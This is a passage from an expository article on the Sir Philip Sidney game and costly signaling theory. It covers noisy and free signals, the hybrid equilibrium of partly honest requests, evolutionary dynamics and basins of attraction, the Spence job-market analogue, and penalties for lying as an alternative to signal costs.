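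Free signals do not require this relief, and errors make them less useful. With the same error rate and k = 0.5, the boundary between saying "fine" and saying "needy" for free moves from a need of 0.071 to 0.105. About half of the "fine" signals donors hear now come from signalers who said "needy", so donors are more generous when they hear "fine", and more signalers choose to say it. Free signaling survives, but the signal reveals only 11 percent of the variation in need, down from 20 percent.

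Errors can also stop communication altogether. In the running two-state example at k = 0.6, a donor gives only if it expects a need of at least 0.67. If errors turn more than 27 percent of signals into the opposite signal, a request no longer raises the donor's estimate to 0.67, so the donor ignores requests. Lachmann and Bergstrom's general theorem for noisy channels still requires each class to cover an unbroken range of need, but it also requires the needier class's signal to be more likely to bring help after accounting for errors. A signal of high need that donors usually mistake for one of low need could not meet that condition.

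Signalers can reduce errors by calling louder or longer, but this takes effort. Biologists distinguish the cost of getting a signal across from the strategic cost, any extra cost that keeps the signal honest. Johnstone's *Efficacy and honesty in communication between relatives* shows that some cost remains even at full relatedness, because a signal must be detectable.

Suppose that in the two-state game a request of cost c reaches the donor with probability 1 − e^(−20c). At k = 1, a needy signaler gains a − d = 0.4 in inclusive fitness if its request reaches the donor. Its best request has a cost of 0.104 and a 7 in 8 chance of reaching the donor. None of this cost is strategic, because the two players want exactly the same thing.

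Such costs can easily outweigh the small benefits of coarse signals. For example, with the two classes in the continuous game at k = 0.5, silence could mean "fine" while a "needy" call must cost something to be heard. The donor would be better off if nobody signaled once the call costs more than 0.006, and the average signaler would be too once it costs more than 0.016.

### New signals within a class

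Another objection comes from *On the evolutionary stability of zero-cost pooled-equilibrium signals*, a 2013 paper by Mark Broom and Graeme Ruxton. They start from models with a fixed number of signals and ask what happens if the form of a signal can vary continuously, as the pitch of a call might. They conclude that shared free signals are then unstable unless something physically limits the variety of signals. Some members of a class that shares a signal benefit from showing that they differ from the rest, so a more complex signal can invade.

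In the continuous game at k = 0.5, donors assume that anyone who says "needy" has a need of 0.54. A signaler whose need is 0.9 would like to correct them. If a new free call appears, events could run like this:

1. Signalers with needs above 0.8 start using the new call, and donors learn to take it as a sign of a need of 0.9.
2. At this relatedness a signaler would most like donors to overestimate its need fourfold. Everyone with a need above 0.18 therefore prefers the new call to the old one, and they switch.
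3. Donors learn that users of the new call have an average need of only 0.59, while those who still use the old one average 0.13. The old call now brings so little help that signalers with needs down to 0.09 switch too.
4. The switching continues until the new call covers every need above about 0.07, which is almost exactly what the old call used to cover.

The invasion succeeds, so, as Broom and Ruxton argue, the original pair of signals was unstable. But the desperate gain nothing lasting, and donors know about as much as before. Free calls can keep replacing one another this way without making communication much more precise.

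A costly new call has more serious effects. Suppose it costs 0.09. The neediest signalers use it first, and they gain because donors recognize how needy they are. As they abandon the old call, donors lower their estimate of how needy its remaining users are, which drives more signalers to the costly call. This stops when everyone with a need above 0.5 uses the costly call.

| | Two free signals | With a third signal that costs 0.09 |
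|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in need that signals reveal | 20% | 77% |
| Signaler's average gain | 0.117 | 0.093 |
| Donor's average gain | 0.033 | 0.017 |

Even the neediest signaler ends up no better off than with two free signals, and a signaler with a need of 0.5 loses nearly half of its gain. Each signaler had good reason to switch, but together they have moved toward the wasteful equilibrium in which every level of need has its own costly signal.

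Whether a class splits depends partly on what donors can do with the extra information. In *Some mistakes go unpunished*, Broom and Ruxton (2011) showed that when stronger signals reduce the signaler's fitness more, n possible responses can support at most n distinct signals, so receivers with only two responses can support at most two. Signalers benefit equally from all signals that produce the same response, so they choose the one that reduces their fitness least.

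A free request is stable for the same reason when all donors are alike. Suppose every donor loses d = 0.4 by giving, needs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and k = 0.8. Signalers want the resource if their need is above 0.32, while donors want to give it only if the need is above 0.5. If everyone above 0.32 asks, their average need is 0.66, so donors grant every request. A signaler in desperate need already gets the resource and would gain nothing from a new call. Broom and Ruxton call a system of this kind "semi-honest", because those who ask are always needier than those who don't, but donors would put the dividing line elsewhere.

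Their limit on the number of signals doesn't apply when receivers differ widely, and they name the continuous Sidney game as an exception. A donor who loses 0.1 by giving and one who loses 0.4 want to start giving at different levels of need, so finer signals can change who gives. The limit also doesn't apply when a parent can vary the amount of food continuously, as in Godfray's model. Nestling begging, the usual application of these models, is therefore more exposed to class-splitting than the original two-state game.

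Limits on the variety of signals do little to protect free signaling in nestlings. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* describes begging as a complex display, which gives a hungry chick many ways to sound or look different. Such a limit is more plausible in Lachmann and Bergstrom's example of cells with only two signals.

The limits of perception may matter more, because a new call can split a class only if donors can tell it from the old one. According to Broom and Ruxton, Johnstone showed in 1994 that when receivers make errors in judging signal strength, models that otherwise predict a continuous range of signals predict all-or-nothing displays instead. He also collected many examples of animals that use only a few levels of signal, often two, to advertise a trait that varies continuously.

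Donors must also respond to the new call in a way that makes it worth using. Broom and Ruxton expect receivers to treat an unfamiliar signal much like the familiar one it most resembles, as animals commonly do. This can undermine a costly signal, because signalers can get the same response with less effort by using a slightly weaker version. Free signals avoid this problem because a caller neither gains nor loses when donors treat a slightly odd "needy" call as an ordinary one.

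While odd calls are rare, selection on how donors respond to them is weak, so donors' habitual response could last a long time. It is less likely to last if the odd calls come mostly from one kind of signaler. If starving chicks sound different simply because they are weak, parents who notice the difference will feed them more, and better-fed chicks will then benefit from making the same sound.

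## Mixtures of honest and false requests, and which outcome evolves

At k = 0.6 in the running example, a request has to cost at least 0.06 to deter healthy signalers, and the signals available to an animal may well cost less than that. If a request costs 0.03, complete honesty is no longer stable. But the cost makes false requests less attractive, and requests can still carry some information.

### The cycle of best responses

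Suppose that signalers ask only when needy, donors give only on request, and c = 0.03.

1. A healthy signaler gets 1.33 by asking and 1.30 by staying silent, so false requests spread.
2. Once everyone asks, a request tells the donor nothing. Giving brings the donor an average of 1.18 and keeping brings 1.25, so donors stop giving.
3. When no donor gives, every request wastes 0.03. Signalers who always ask waste it twice as often as those who ask only when needy, so honest signalers gain ground.
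4. When most signalers are honest, a donor gains 0.08 by granting a needy signaler's request, so trust spreads again.

Kane and Zollman compare this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. One of the players always wants to turn their coin over, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. A pair of mixtures can be stable if each leaves the other player with nothing to gain by switching.

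### The hybrid equilibrium

In the Sidney game, the stable mixture is called the hybrid equilibrium. Needy signalers always ask, some healthy ones ask too, and donors grant only some requests. Huttegger and Zollman explain that biologists can interpret such a mixture in two ways. Each animal may act at random, or the population may contain fixed types in the right proportions. In this game, the types are honest signalers and signalers that always ask, along with trusting donors and donors that never give.

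The proportions follow from two conditions. Let x be the chance that a signaler who asks is really needy. A donor who gives loses d and gains k times the asker's expected need, xa + (1 − x)b. It is indifferent between giving and keeping when

x = (d − kb)/(k(a − b)).

In the example this is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73. Half of all signalers are needy and all of them ask, so x is 0.73 when about 36 percent of the healthy ones also ask.

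Let g be the chance that a donor grants a request. A healthy signaler who asks spends c and gains b − kd if the donor gives. It is indifferent between asking and silence when

g = c/(b − kd).

With c = 0.03 this is 0.03/0.06, so donors grant half of all requests.

Kane and Zollman list three requirements for the mixture. The donor must want to help the needy but not the healthy, the signal must cost less than b − kd, and a donor who knows only the odds that a signaler is needy must prefer to keep the resource. If the last condition failed, donors would keep giving even when every healthy signaler asked, and nothing would limit false requests.

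The donor's payoffs determine how often healthy signalers ask, and the signaler's payoffs determine how often donors give. Raising the signal's cost, as long as it stays below 0.06, therefore makes donors grant requests more often but does not reduce false requests. Healthy signalers ask more often when need is more common. If one signaler in ten is needy, 4 percent of healthy signalers ask, and if seven in ten are, 85 percent do. In both cases, 73 percent of those who ask are needy.

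### As the request becomes free

The table shows average inclusive fitness at k = 0.6 for different signal costs.

| Outcome | Signal cost | Healthy signalers who ask | Requests granted | Signaler | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, no giving | – | None | – | 1.050 | 1.270 |
| Hybrid | 0.01 | 36% | 17% | 1.092 | 1.266 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 | 36% | 50% | 1.175 | 1.258 |
| Hybrid | 0.05 | 36% | 83% | 1.258 | 1.250 |
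| Honest requests | 0.06 | None | 100% | 1.300 | 1.292 |

As c approaches zero, a request remains just as informative, but donors respond to it less and less often. In the limit, they ignore requests, and both players get the same payoffs as if no one made requests. The hybrid therefore lies between this outcome and the one in which requests are costly enough that donors always believe them.

Signalers always gain from the hybrid compared with silence, but donors always lose. A donor that is indifferent between giving and keeping does no better than if it refused every request, and it also bears its share, k, of the signaling costs. Quanta Magazine (2013) reported that Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger, whose work brought the hybrid to wider notice, had solved two problems with a model of partial honesty: how a population could reach a signaling equilibrium, and why it would adopt signals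 that left both parties worse off. In the two-state Sidney game, the hybrid solves the second problem only for signalers, because donors would still prefer that nobody signaled.

The hybrid is easy to confuse with partial pooling because signalers with different needs share a signal in both. In partial pooling, all signalers with the same need behave alike, and donors always respond to a given signal in the same way. In the hybrid, two equally healthy signalers may behave differently, and so may two donors who hear the same request. Partial pooling needs at least three levels of need and can work with cost-free signals, while the hybrid needs only two levels but requires a signal with some cost. Kane and Zollman regard the hybrid as closer to the "cheating" equilibria in models of animal fights, where honest and dishonest threats coexist.

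### How populations change

Whether a population reaches an equilibrium depends on how its mix of strategies changes, and most work on the Sidney game models this change with the replicator dynamics. A strategy's share of the population grows if the strategy earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. The share changes faster when the difference is bigger. Signalers and donors usually form two separate populations, and each strategy's payoff depends on the current mix of strategies in the other population.

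In the running example with c = 0.03, suppose half of signalers are honest and half always ask, while 80 percent of donors grant requests and the rest never give. Honest signalers average 1.259 and those who always ask average 1.268. After one generation, the share who always ask rises from 50 percent to about 50.2 percent. As it keeps rising, donors who grant requests start to become less common, and the population moves around the cycle described above.

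According to Huttegger and Zollman's analysis, which Kane and Zollman summarize, a population containing only these four strategies circles the hybrid in a closed loop. Averaged over a full loop, the shares match the equilibrium, so about 36 percent of healthy signalers still ask falsely. If a few individuals play other strategies, selection removes them as long as the population is near the hybrid. A signaler that never asks, for instance, gives up 0.25 in inclusive fitness every time it is needy. On a very wide loop, however, donors who grant requests can become so rare, below about 5 percent in the example, that never asking is the best strategy. The population may then stop signaling.

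Huttegger and Zollman state that the Sidney game's hybrid, the partly honest outcome, is not evolutionarily stable, although Quanta Magazine described it that way. After a small disturbance, the population circles nearby in a closed loop without returning to where it was. This weaker stability is fragile, because small changes in the model can turn the loops into spirals. When Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack simulated the game in separate generations instead of continuous time (*The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*), the population spiraled outward. Mutation has the opposite effect, because a steady supply of mutants can pull the population back toward the middle of the loop. Kane and Zollman cite later work in which mutation made the hybrid more important in a similar game.

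### Which outcome attracts more populations

The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting mixes that lead to it. Researchers estimate its size by drawing many starting mixes at random and counting how many end at each outcome.

Costly honest signaling does poorly by this measure. Huttegger and Zollman studied games in which players' interests conflict and the signal costs enough to deter lying. Honest signaling is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in these games, but populations evolved silence more often than honesty, and in some cases fewer than 20 percent reached honesty. With less costly signals, more populations reached the hybrid than had reached honesty in the corresponding games.

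That study used particular payoff values, so its results might not have held for others. Kane and Zollman instead drew 1,000 random games, choosing every payoff, the relatedness, the signal cost and the probability of need uniformly between 0 and 1, and keeping only games in which costly honesty was an equilibrium. They ran each game from 1,000 random starting mixes for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mix led to honesty. They then drew 1,000 more games in which the hybrid was an equilibrium, and ran these for 50,000 generations because populations change slowly near that equilibrium. The hybrid evolved considerably more often than honesty had.

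In both sets, honesty evolved most often when the signal cost was close to the minimum that deters lying, and the hybrid evolved most often when the cost was low but not extremely low. The payoffs of needy signalers help explain why. If the remaining donors all refuse, asking benefits a needy signaler only when the share of donors who grant requests exceeds c/(a − kd). In the running example at k = 0.6, that share is 5 percent for a signal that costs 0.03 and 54 percent for one that costs 0.3. A very costly signal can therefore disappear before enough donors respond to it. When the cost is almost zero, the hybrid is so close to silence that populations easily end up silent instead.

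These two experiments use different games, and a population with both kinds of signal might behave differently from either. Kane and Zollman therefore let signalers choose between silence, a lower-cost signal that doesn't deter lying, and a higher-cost signal that does. Each of 1,000 new random games had both an honest equilibrium using the higher-cost signal and a hybrid equilibrium using the lower-cost one. In the vast majority of games, more populations evolved the hybrid. Honesty evolved more often only when the higher-cost signal still cost very little and the lower-cost one cost almost nothing.

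The game with two signals also has an equilibrium in which needy signalers switch between the high-cost and low-cost signals while healthy ones switch between the low-cost signal and silence. Both types must be indifferent between their two options at the same rate of giving, which is possible only if the cost of one signal has the exact value that the cost of the other requires. In the running example, where the low-cost signal costs 0.03, the high-cost signal would have to cost exactly 0.31. Kane and Zollman therefore dismiss this equilibrium as an evolutionary outcome.

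### Whether a small basin matters

Signal cost was supposed to explain why animals are honest. Huttegger and Zollman use the small basins of attraction to question that explanation. They argue that if the cost that keeps honesty stable also makes it hard to evolve, we should doubt the explanation of its stability too.

That inference is weaker if populations can move from one outcome to another. They can't in Kane and Zollman's simulations, which leave out mutation and drift (the random change in a strategy's share that occurs in any finite population). The results therefore show where populations first settle, not where they spend most of their time over a longer period.

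Suppose that a population in the running example has settled at the hybrid with a signal that costs 0.03, and that a signal costing 0.07 is also available. Nobody uses the costlier signal, so donors' response to it can drift without selection acting on it. If more than about 57 percent of donors come to grant requests made with the costlier signal, needy signalers do better by using it. Healthy signalers never do, because they would lose 0.07 to gain at most 0.06. Donors who grant these requests therefore help only the needy, so such donors spread and the population becomes honest.

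Drift in the opposite direction is less likely to succeed. In an honest population that uses the high-cost signal, donors may drift toward granting low-cost requests. But healthy signalers start making these requests when half of donors grant them, while needy signalers switch only when more than 93 percent do. Selection therefore turns against granting low-cost requests before needy signalers would benefit from making them.

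This asymmetry could favor honesty in the long run, but if healthy mutants often send the costly signal, donors who respond by giving will lose fitness even while the signal is rare. Kane and Zollman acknowledge that nobody had yet established how important the hybrid remains in models that include drift.

### The same mixture in the job market

Economists have studied a related problem using Michael Spence's 1973 model, in which workers use education to show employers how able they are. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but able workers can get it at half the cost that less able workers face. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) used a simplified version of this model and was among the first studies to examine how the hybrid equilibrium behaves over time.

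An able worker produces 2 and a less able one 1, and employers pay workers what they expect them to produce. A less able worker who passes as able therefore earns 1 more. If the education needed to pass costs that worker more than 1, only able workers get it. If it costs less, say e, there is a hybrid equilibrium in which a fraction e of employers trust education as a sign of ability, while the others ignore it and pay the average wage. The chance that a less able worker gets educated equals the share of able workers in the population. So, as in the Sidney game, a higher signal cost makes receivers more trusting without making imitation less common.

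Wagner found the same endless cycles under the replicator dynamics. Under the best response dynamics, in which a few individuals at a time switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff, the population converges on the hybrid. Under both rules, the hybrid attracted a larger share of starting mixes than honest signaling did. This remained true when workers could choose between two levels of education, one easy enough to fake and one not. The two models differ when signaling barely reduces the signaler's payoff. In that case, the hybrid rarely evolved in Kane and Zollman's simulations, but nearly every starting mix led to it under Wagner's best response dynamics.

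The equilibrium conditions of the Sidney game allow honest signals to have a wide range of costs, and Wagner's model also suggests which costs are more likely. When Wagner offered workers two levels of education that were both costly enough to prove ability, more populations settled on the less costly one. Under the best response dynamics, the more costly one wasn't stable. If the same holds for begging, honest signals should tend toward the minimum cost. That would give Bergstrom and Lachmann a reason to use the minimum beyond its being a generous assumption.

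In other models of the job market, honesty prevails. Wagner describes a 2001 model by Hans Jørgen Jacobsen, Mogens Jensen and Birgitte Sloth, in which individuals with limited memories respond to recent play and sometimes make mistakes. Whenever honest equilibria exist, the population spends almost all of its time, over the long run, at the one with the lowest signaling cost. This would be expected if chance events can move a population out of the hybrid more easily than out of honesty. The hybrid's advantage in simulations therefore depends partly on the absence of such events.

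### Starting from silence

The ancestors of a signaling species presumably didn't signal, so instead of random starting mixes, Harrington and colleagues used populations in which 97 percent of signalers never asked and 97 percent of donors never gave, with 1 percent playing each of the other strategies. For each type of equilibrium, they drew a million random sets of payoffs that allowed it and let each population evolve for 1,000 generations. Honest signaling was the hardest equilibrium to reach, followed by the hybrid.

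Both the hybrid and costly honesty have trouble getting started when few donors respond to requests. If only one donor in a hundred grants requests, and no donor gives to silent signalers, a needy signaler in the running example gains from asking only if a request costs less than 0.0056. The hybrid uses less costly signals, so it is more likely to get started, though still unlikely. Kane and Zollman's results therefore show that the hybrid has an advantage over costly honesty, but they leave the origin of signaling largely unexplained.

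A population can get stuck without communication even when no one has a reason to lie. Huttegger and Zollman review work on a simpler game devised by the philosopher David Lewis, in which sender and receiver always want the same thing. With two equally likely states, virtually every starting mix of strategies evolves to perfect communication. With three equally likely states, about 5 percent of starting mixes lead to signals that only partly distinguish the states. If there are two states and one is nine times as likely as the other, many starting mixes don't lead to perfect communication, because a receiver that always acts as though the common state holds is already right 90 percent of the time. The same reasoning explains why, in the Sidney game, even clones can fail to communicate when need is very common or very rare.

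### The strategies that models leave out

Some analyses leave out the reverse code, in which only healthy signalers signal and donors give only to silent ones. The signaler's strategy and the donor's strategy are best replies to each other, so if a model leaves out one, the other looks pointless.

Under conflict, the reverse code can't be an equilibrium, because a healthy signaler would have to incur the signal cost c to turn down a resource it wants. It will do so only if kd − c is at least b. In the running example, that requires k above 0.75, where free requests are honest anyway. At k = 0.8, c can be at most 0.02. Harrington and colleagues found that this equilibrium is easier to reach from silence than ordinary honesty is, but the comparison is between different games, because the reverse code is stable only when interests agree.

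Including the reverse code can change which outcome a population evolves toward, even where that code is not an equilibrium. One example is a population with k = 0.65 and c = 0.05, values that make ordinary honesty stable, in which all available strategies start out equally common.

| | Without the reverse code | With the reverse code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a signal comes from a needy signaler | 67% | 50% |
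| Chance of needy that a donor requires | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of receiving the resource after a signal | 67% | 50% |
| Chance of receiving it after silence | 33% | 50% |
| Best strategy for signalers | Signal only if needy | Never signal |
| Best strategy for donors | Give only if there is a signal | Never give |

With three strategies on each side, the starting mix makes signals believable and worth sending, so the population initially moves toward honesty. Adding the two reversed strategies cancels that advantage, and the population initially moves toward silence instead. A model that omits the reversed strategies therefore starts with a bias toward honest signaling.

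The omission also hides one way in which giving without requests can persist. If donors give to everyone and nobody signals, donors who give only to silent signalers do exactly as well as the rest. As these donors become more common, asking becomes harmful, because they give nothing to a signaler who asks. The artificial learners in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study adopted unprompted giving, which the researchers liken to this strategy.

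The hybrid equilibrium depends less on which strategies the model includes. Kane and Zollman report that Huttegger and Zollman first found it in the reduced cycle of four strategies, then showed it remains an equilibrium when signalers and donors can also use the other four.

### Finite populations and searches by computer

The replicator dynamics treats populations as infinitely large. Harrington and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 and 1,000 individuals in which strategies mutated at a rate of 1 percent. Each individual played 50 games with random partners, and the best performers in small, randomly chosen groups reproduced. Honest signaling could persist, but the cycles between honest and false requests didn't appear as they had in the infinite population. "Signal only if healthy", which nearly disappeared from the infinite population, invaded the finite one.

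This result is weak evidence that real populations can't sustain the hybrid. Selecting the best of each group rewards tiny differences in payoff as much as large ones. Harrington and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this method can't, in general, settle on stable mixtures of strategies, so the failure may come from the selection method rather than the population size.

Johnstone and Grafen (1993) published another version of the game that allows some deception without mixing. Most signalers are honest, but a distinct minority benefits from signaling when it shouldn't. Donors keep responding because the signal is "honest on average". Hamblin (2007), in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*, used a genetic algorithm to test whether populations would evolve to this outcome. A genetic algorithm represents each strategy as a string of code and improves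 a population of strings through selection, mutation and recombination, so it can search games too complicated to solve by hand.

The search found a solution that Johnstone and Grafen had not described. Hamblin found several more by varying the payoffs while keeping the original outcome evolutionarily stable. Hamblin and Hurd (2009), in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling*, presented the argument to biologists, who had often cited the original model to support the idea that animals can tolerate a few cheats. Johnstone and Grafen had shown that a population at the original outcome would stay there, but they had not ruled out other outcomes or shown that evolution would lead to this one.

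### Neighbors and changing signals

Most of these models also assume that partners meet at random. Huttegger and Zollman describe simulations of Lewis's game in which individuals interact only with those nearby. Every run ended with neighboring regions using opposite codes, each of which worked well locally. This mix of codes is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, so a researcher who looked only for such strategies would have missed it. But Lewis's game gives signalers no reason to lie, so local interaction might work differently where healthy signalers want to exaggerate.

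Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) studied such temptations in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, using a model in which signals can keep changing. The players have no hidden state of need. Each sends one of 100 signals, which differ in cost, and decides whether to cooperate based on the partner's signal. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating, a signal that attracted cooperation spread until players exploited it, then lost its effect and was replaced by another. The population never settled on a trusted signal, but some cooperation survived. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates, players settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals.

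The turnover in the prisoner's dilemma resembles the cycle behind the hybrid, except that a discredited signal is replaced by a new one instead of recovering. Abolhasani and colleagues also placed players on a grid where they interacted and competed only with their neighbors. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma increased and individual signals lasted longer, because groups of neighbors that shared a signal and responded to it in the same way were harder to exploit. Relatives often live near one another, so local interaction might also prolong the trusting phase of the Sidney game's cycle. A model of this effect would have to include competition between neighboring kin for the same resources.

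## Penalties for lying in place of costs for asking

So far the signal cost c has been the same for every signaler, which means that honest signalers bear a cost that matters only for deterring liars. Suppose instead that a request costs a needy signaler c_N and a healthy one c_H. If the donor gives only on request, the needy ask and the healthy stay silent when

c_N ≤ a − kd and c_H ≥ b − kd.

The old minimum cost, b − kd, now applies only to the healthy signaler. The needy signaler's cost has an upper limit but no lower one. It can be zero or even negative, in which case signaling benefits the needy signaler whatever the donor does.

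In the running example at k = 0.6, a false request must cost at least 0.06, while an honest one can cost anything up to 0.56. The 0.06 can be an average across false requests, so if one in five is detected, a penalty of 0.3 is enough. If only one in twenty is detected, the penalty must be 1.2, which is more than a signaler can lose, since its own payoff is at most 1.

When honest requests cost nothing, the signaler averages 1.33 and the donor 1.31, compared with 1.30 and 1.292 when every request costs 0.06. In the earlier case where costly signals left both players worse off (k = 0.5, with 80% of signalers needy), free honest requests give the donor 1.305, slightly more than the 1.30 it gets by always giving. The signaler still does better when nobody signals, averaging 1.40 instead of 1.35, because it then gets the resource even when healthy.

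A negative cost also makes it easier for signaling to start. Suppose that signaling raises a needy signaler's fitness by 0.02 and lowers a healthy one's by 0.06. Needy signalers then signal even if no donor responds. Any donor who responds helps only the needy and gains 0.08 each time, so a population without signaling can't last.

### Free honesty despite conflict

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, argued that even unrelated parties with conflicting interests can exchange honest signals at no cost. In their simplest model, signalers differ in quality and benefit from seeming better than they are. A signaler can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost, but advertising more is lethal. Signalers therefore advertise their true quality and bear no cost.

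A lethal penalty is unrealistic, but the result doesn't depend on it:

1. A signaler must not gain by claiming slightly more than the truth. At the true level, the cost of a signal therefore has to rise as fast as the benefit of being believed.
2. This fixes how steeply the cost rises at that one point. The total cost of an honest signal also depends on how steeply it rises at all the lower levels.
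3. If each type of signaler has its own cost schedule, the cost can stay almost flat below the truth and rise sharply just before it. The total can then be as small as we like.

If all signalers face the same cost schedule, the third step fails, because a claim that is honest for one signaler can be an exaggeration for another. The cost then has to rise at every level. That is why honest signals were so costly in the continuous Sidney game, where the neediest signaler lost 0.19 at k = 0.5.

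If only exaggeration is penalized in that game, a signaler with need n must lose k(1 − k²)n per unit of overstatement to keep signals honest. At k = 0.5, a signaler whose need is 0.8 must lose 0.03 for claiming 0.9. Donors then learn every signaler's exact need, and honest signalers lose nothing. The signaler gains 0.146 on average and the donor 0.042, compared with 0.117 and 0.033 when signals are free and divide signalers into two classes.

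Lachmann and colleagues constructed smooth cost schedules of this kind for the two standard models of costly signaling. In Godfray's model of begging, an honest chick loses less than 0.001 in fitness. But they don't expect all signals to be free. For example, if the main cost of begging is that it attracts predators, that cost may be the same for a hungry chick and a full one, and then honest begging has to be costly.

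Experimenters should measure the cost of deviating from an honest signal rather than the normal cost of sending one. The theory predicts what happens to a signaler that overstates the truth, so Lachmann and colleagues recommend altering signals and observing the consequences. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, did this with a cichlid fish that darkens a stripe on its face when it is ready to fight. They artificially darkened or paled the stripe, let each fish react to its own reflection, and concluded that attacks by other fish keep the signal honest.

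### When others can check

Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock's tail with the dark throat patch of the male sparrow, which indicates fighting ability. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she mates, because it shows only in her offspring. Sparrows can check a rival's claim by approaching him or starting a fight, and they attack birds that fight less well than their patches indicate. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict low-cost signals where the parties' interests agree or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

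Penalties imposed by others may also keep signals honest for longer than production costs do. Natural selection favors signalers that produce the same signal at lower cost, which can eventually undermine its honesty. Signalers cannot lower a penalty this way when receivers impose it.

But receivers can mistake an honest request for a lie and punish it. Suppose that donors in the running example impose a penalty of 0.3, catch one false request in five, and mistake one honest request in fifty for a lie. Honest requests then cost 0.006 on average. If donors instead mistake one honest request in five for a lie, honest and false requests cost the same, and penalties lose their advantage over signal costs. Lachmann and colleagues expect selection to favor clearer signals when misunderstandings lead to punishment.

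Penalties also suit language better than production costs. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a fairly sympathetic kinsman for food, using three words for foods and three for numbers. If the word "two" were costly enough to stop someone who needs one goat from requesting two, it would be too costly to use when asking for apples. No set of word costs would keep all nine requests both honest and worth making. Penalties avoid this problem because a listener can apply them to a false request as a whole.

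### How many cost schedules work

The 2019 work by Számadó and colleagues has already supplied two rules for honest begging, one based on the parent's loss and one on the chick's gain, along with mixtures of the two. The same approach works in the continuous Sidney game. For a signaler with true need n that claims a need of v, the first rule gives a cost of k(1 − k²)v²/2 and the second gives k(1 − k²)nv. Twice the first minus the second is

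k(1 − k²)v(v − n).

An honest claim, with v = n, carries no penalty at any level of need. At k = 0.5, a signaler whose need is 0.4 gains 0.014 in extra help by claiming 0.5, but incurs a penalty of 0.019. If it claims 0.3, it receives a bonus of 0.011 under the formula but loses help worth 0.016.

Számadó and colleagues argue that because so many schedules work, game theory alone can't predict which honest equilibrium a population will reach. They think the most important open question about communication between parents and young is whether the cost of begging depends on the chick's condition.

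Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, developed a general method for finding such schedules:

1. Write B for the signaler's benefit from receiving an amount z of the resource, and T for the effect of the signal itself on the signaler's fitness. Total fitness is B + T.
2. Find ẑ, the amount the receiver would give if it knew the signaler's condition.
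3. Near ẑ, let T = D − B′·(z − ẑ) − (B″/2 + ε)·(z − ẑ)² + …, where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B at ẑ.
4. The term with B′ cancels the temptation to ask for slightly more. The next term, with ε above zero, ensures that the signaler's fitness is at a peak when it asks for ẑ.
5. D is the effect of an honest signal on fitness. Neither condition restricts it, so it can be negative, zero or positive.

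The paper illustrates how freely D can be chosen with an example in which it rises and falls in waves as the signaler's condition changes. The method also covers models that multiply the two effects, as Maynard Smith's original Sidney game does. Honest signals can still be cost-free or beneficial in these models, but the terms are no longer independent, because a signaler that gains 5 percent by exaggerating slightly must lose about 5 percent through the signal.

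According to Számadó and colleagues, honesty was costly in earlier models because those models added the assumptions that stronger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality signalers send no signal and bear no cost. Without these assumptions, the theory allows honest signals that benefit the signaler even if nobody responds. It also predicts that cheating is less efficient than honesty, and that the cost of honest signals does not indicate how stable they are. An experiment could contradict the theory by showing that signalers with conflicting interests lose nothing when they exaggerate and receivers believe them.

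The method has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. It covers only small departures from honesty, so a schedule that deters slight exaggeration could still leave a large lie profitable. In the two-state game every lie is large, so deterring lies depends on the condition c_H ≥ b − kd. The method also doesn't show where a suitable schedule would come from, or whether a population would evolve toward it.

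Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists can fully reject the handicap principle. They are right about Zahavi's claim that honesty requires waste. But if a signal's cost can't vary with the signaler's condition, the calculations for costly signals still hold, and a needy signaler in the running example still has to bear a cost of at least 0.06. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) also reject the principle and propose replacing it with signalling trade-off theory, in which signals are honest because deception costs more than it gains. They argue that explanations based on social punishment also depend on such trade-offs.

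### Who bears the cost of punishing

A penalty deters lying only if somebody is willing to impose it. In the Sidney game, the donor has a stake in the signaler, so punishing a liar hurts the donor too. At k = 0.6, a penalty of 0.3 lowers the donor's inclusive fitness by 0.18, on top of any loss from effort or risk. The donor can't undo the lie, so it gains only if the punishment prevents later ones. Granting a false request lowers the donor's inclusive fitness by 0.22, so preventing one that it would have granted justifies the punishment if the loss from effort and risk is less than 0.04.

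When punishing a liar benefits other donors, each donor would do better to leave the punishing to someone else. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, compares this to the second-order free-rider problem in research on cooperation, where punishing those who don't contribute is itself a contribution that individuals can avoid. Fraser mentions two possible solutions. Punishers may gain something that outweighs their losses, perhaps by showing off their own quality. Or, as the philosopher Kim Sterelny suggested, individuals may avoid known liars when choosing partners, which takes no extra effort from anyone who was already selective. The second solution is less available to a parent, which can't swap a dishonest chick for an honest one.

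Two influential books on animal signals, by Maynard Smith and Harper and by Searcy and Nowicki, don't count signals kept honest by punishment as costly signals, on the grounds that honest signalers may bear no cost and that punishment itself needs explaining. Fraser rejects both reasons. Both books count the risk of attack by predators and rivals as a signal cost, though those attacks need explaining too. And in Fraser's view, any costly signal is kept honest by the difference between what it costs honest and dishonest signalers. On this reading, the free signals of Lachmann and colleagues are an example of costly signaling theory, not an objection to it. Much of the dispute is about terminology, since both sides agree that signalers must not benefit from lying.

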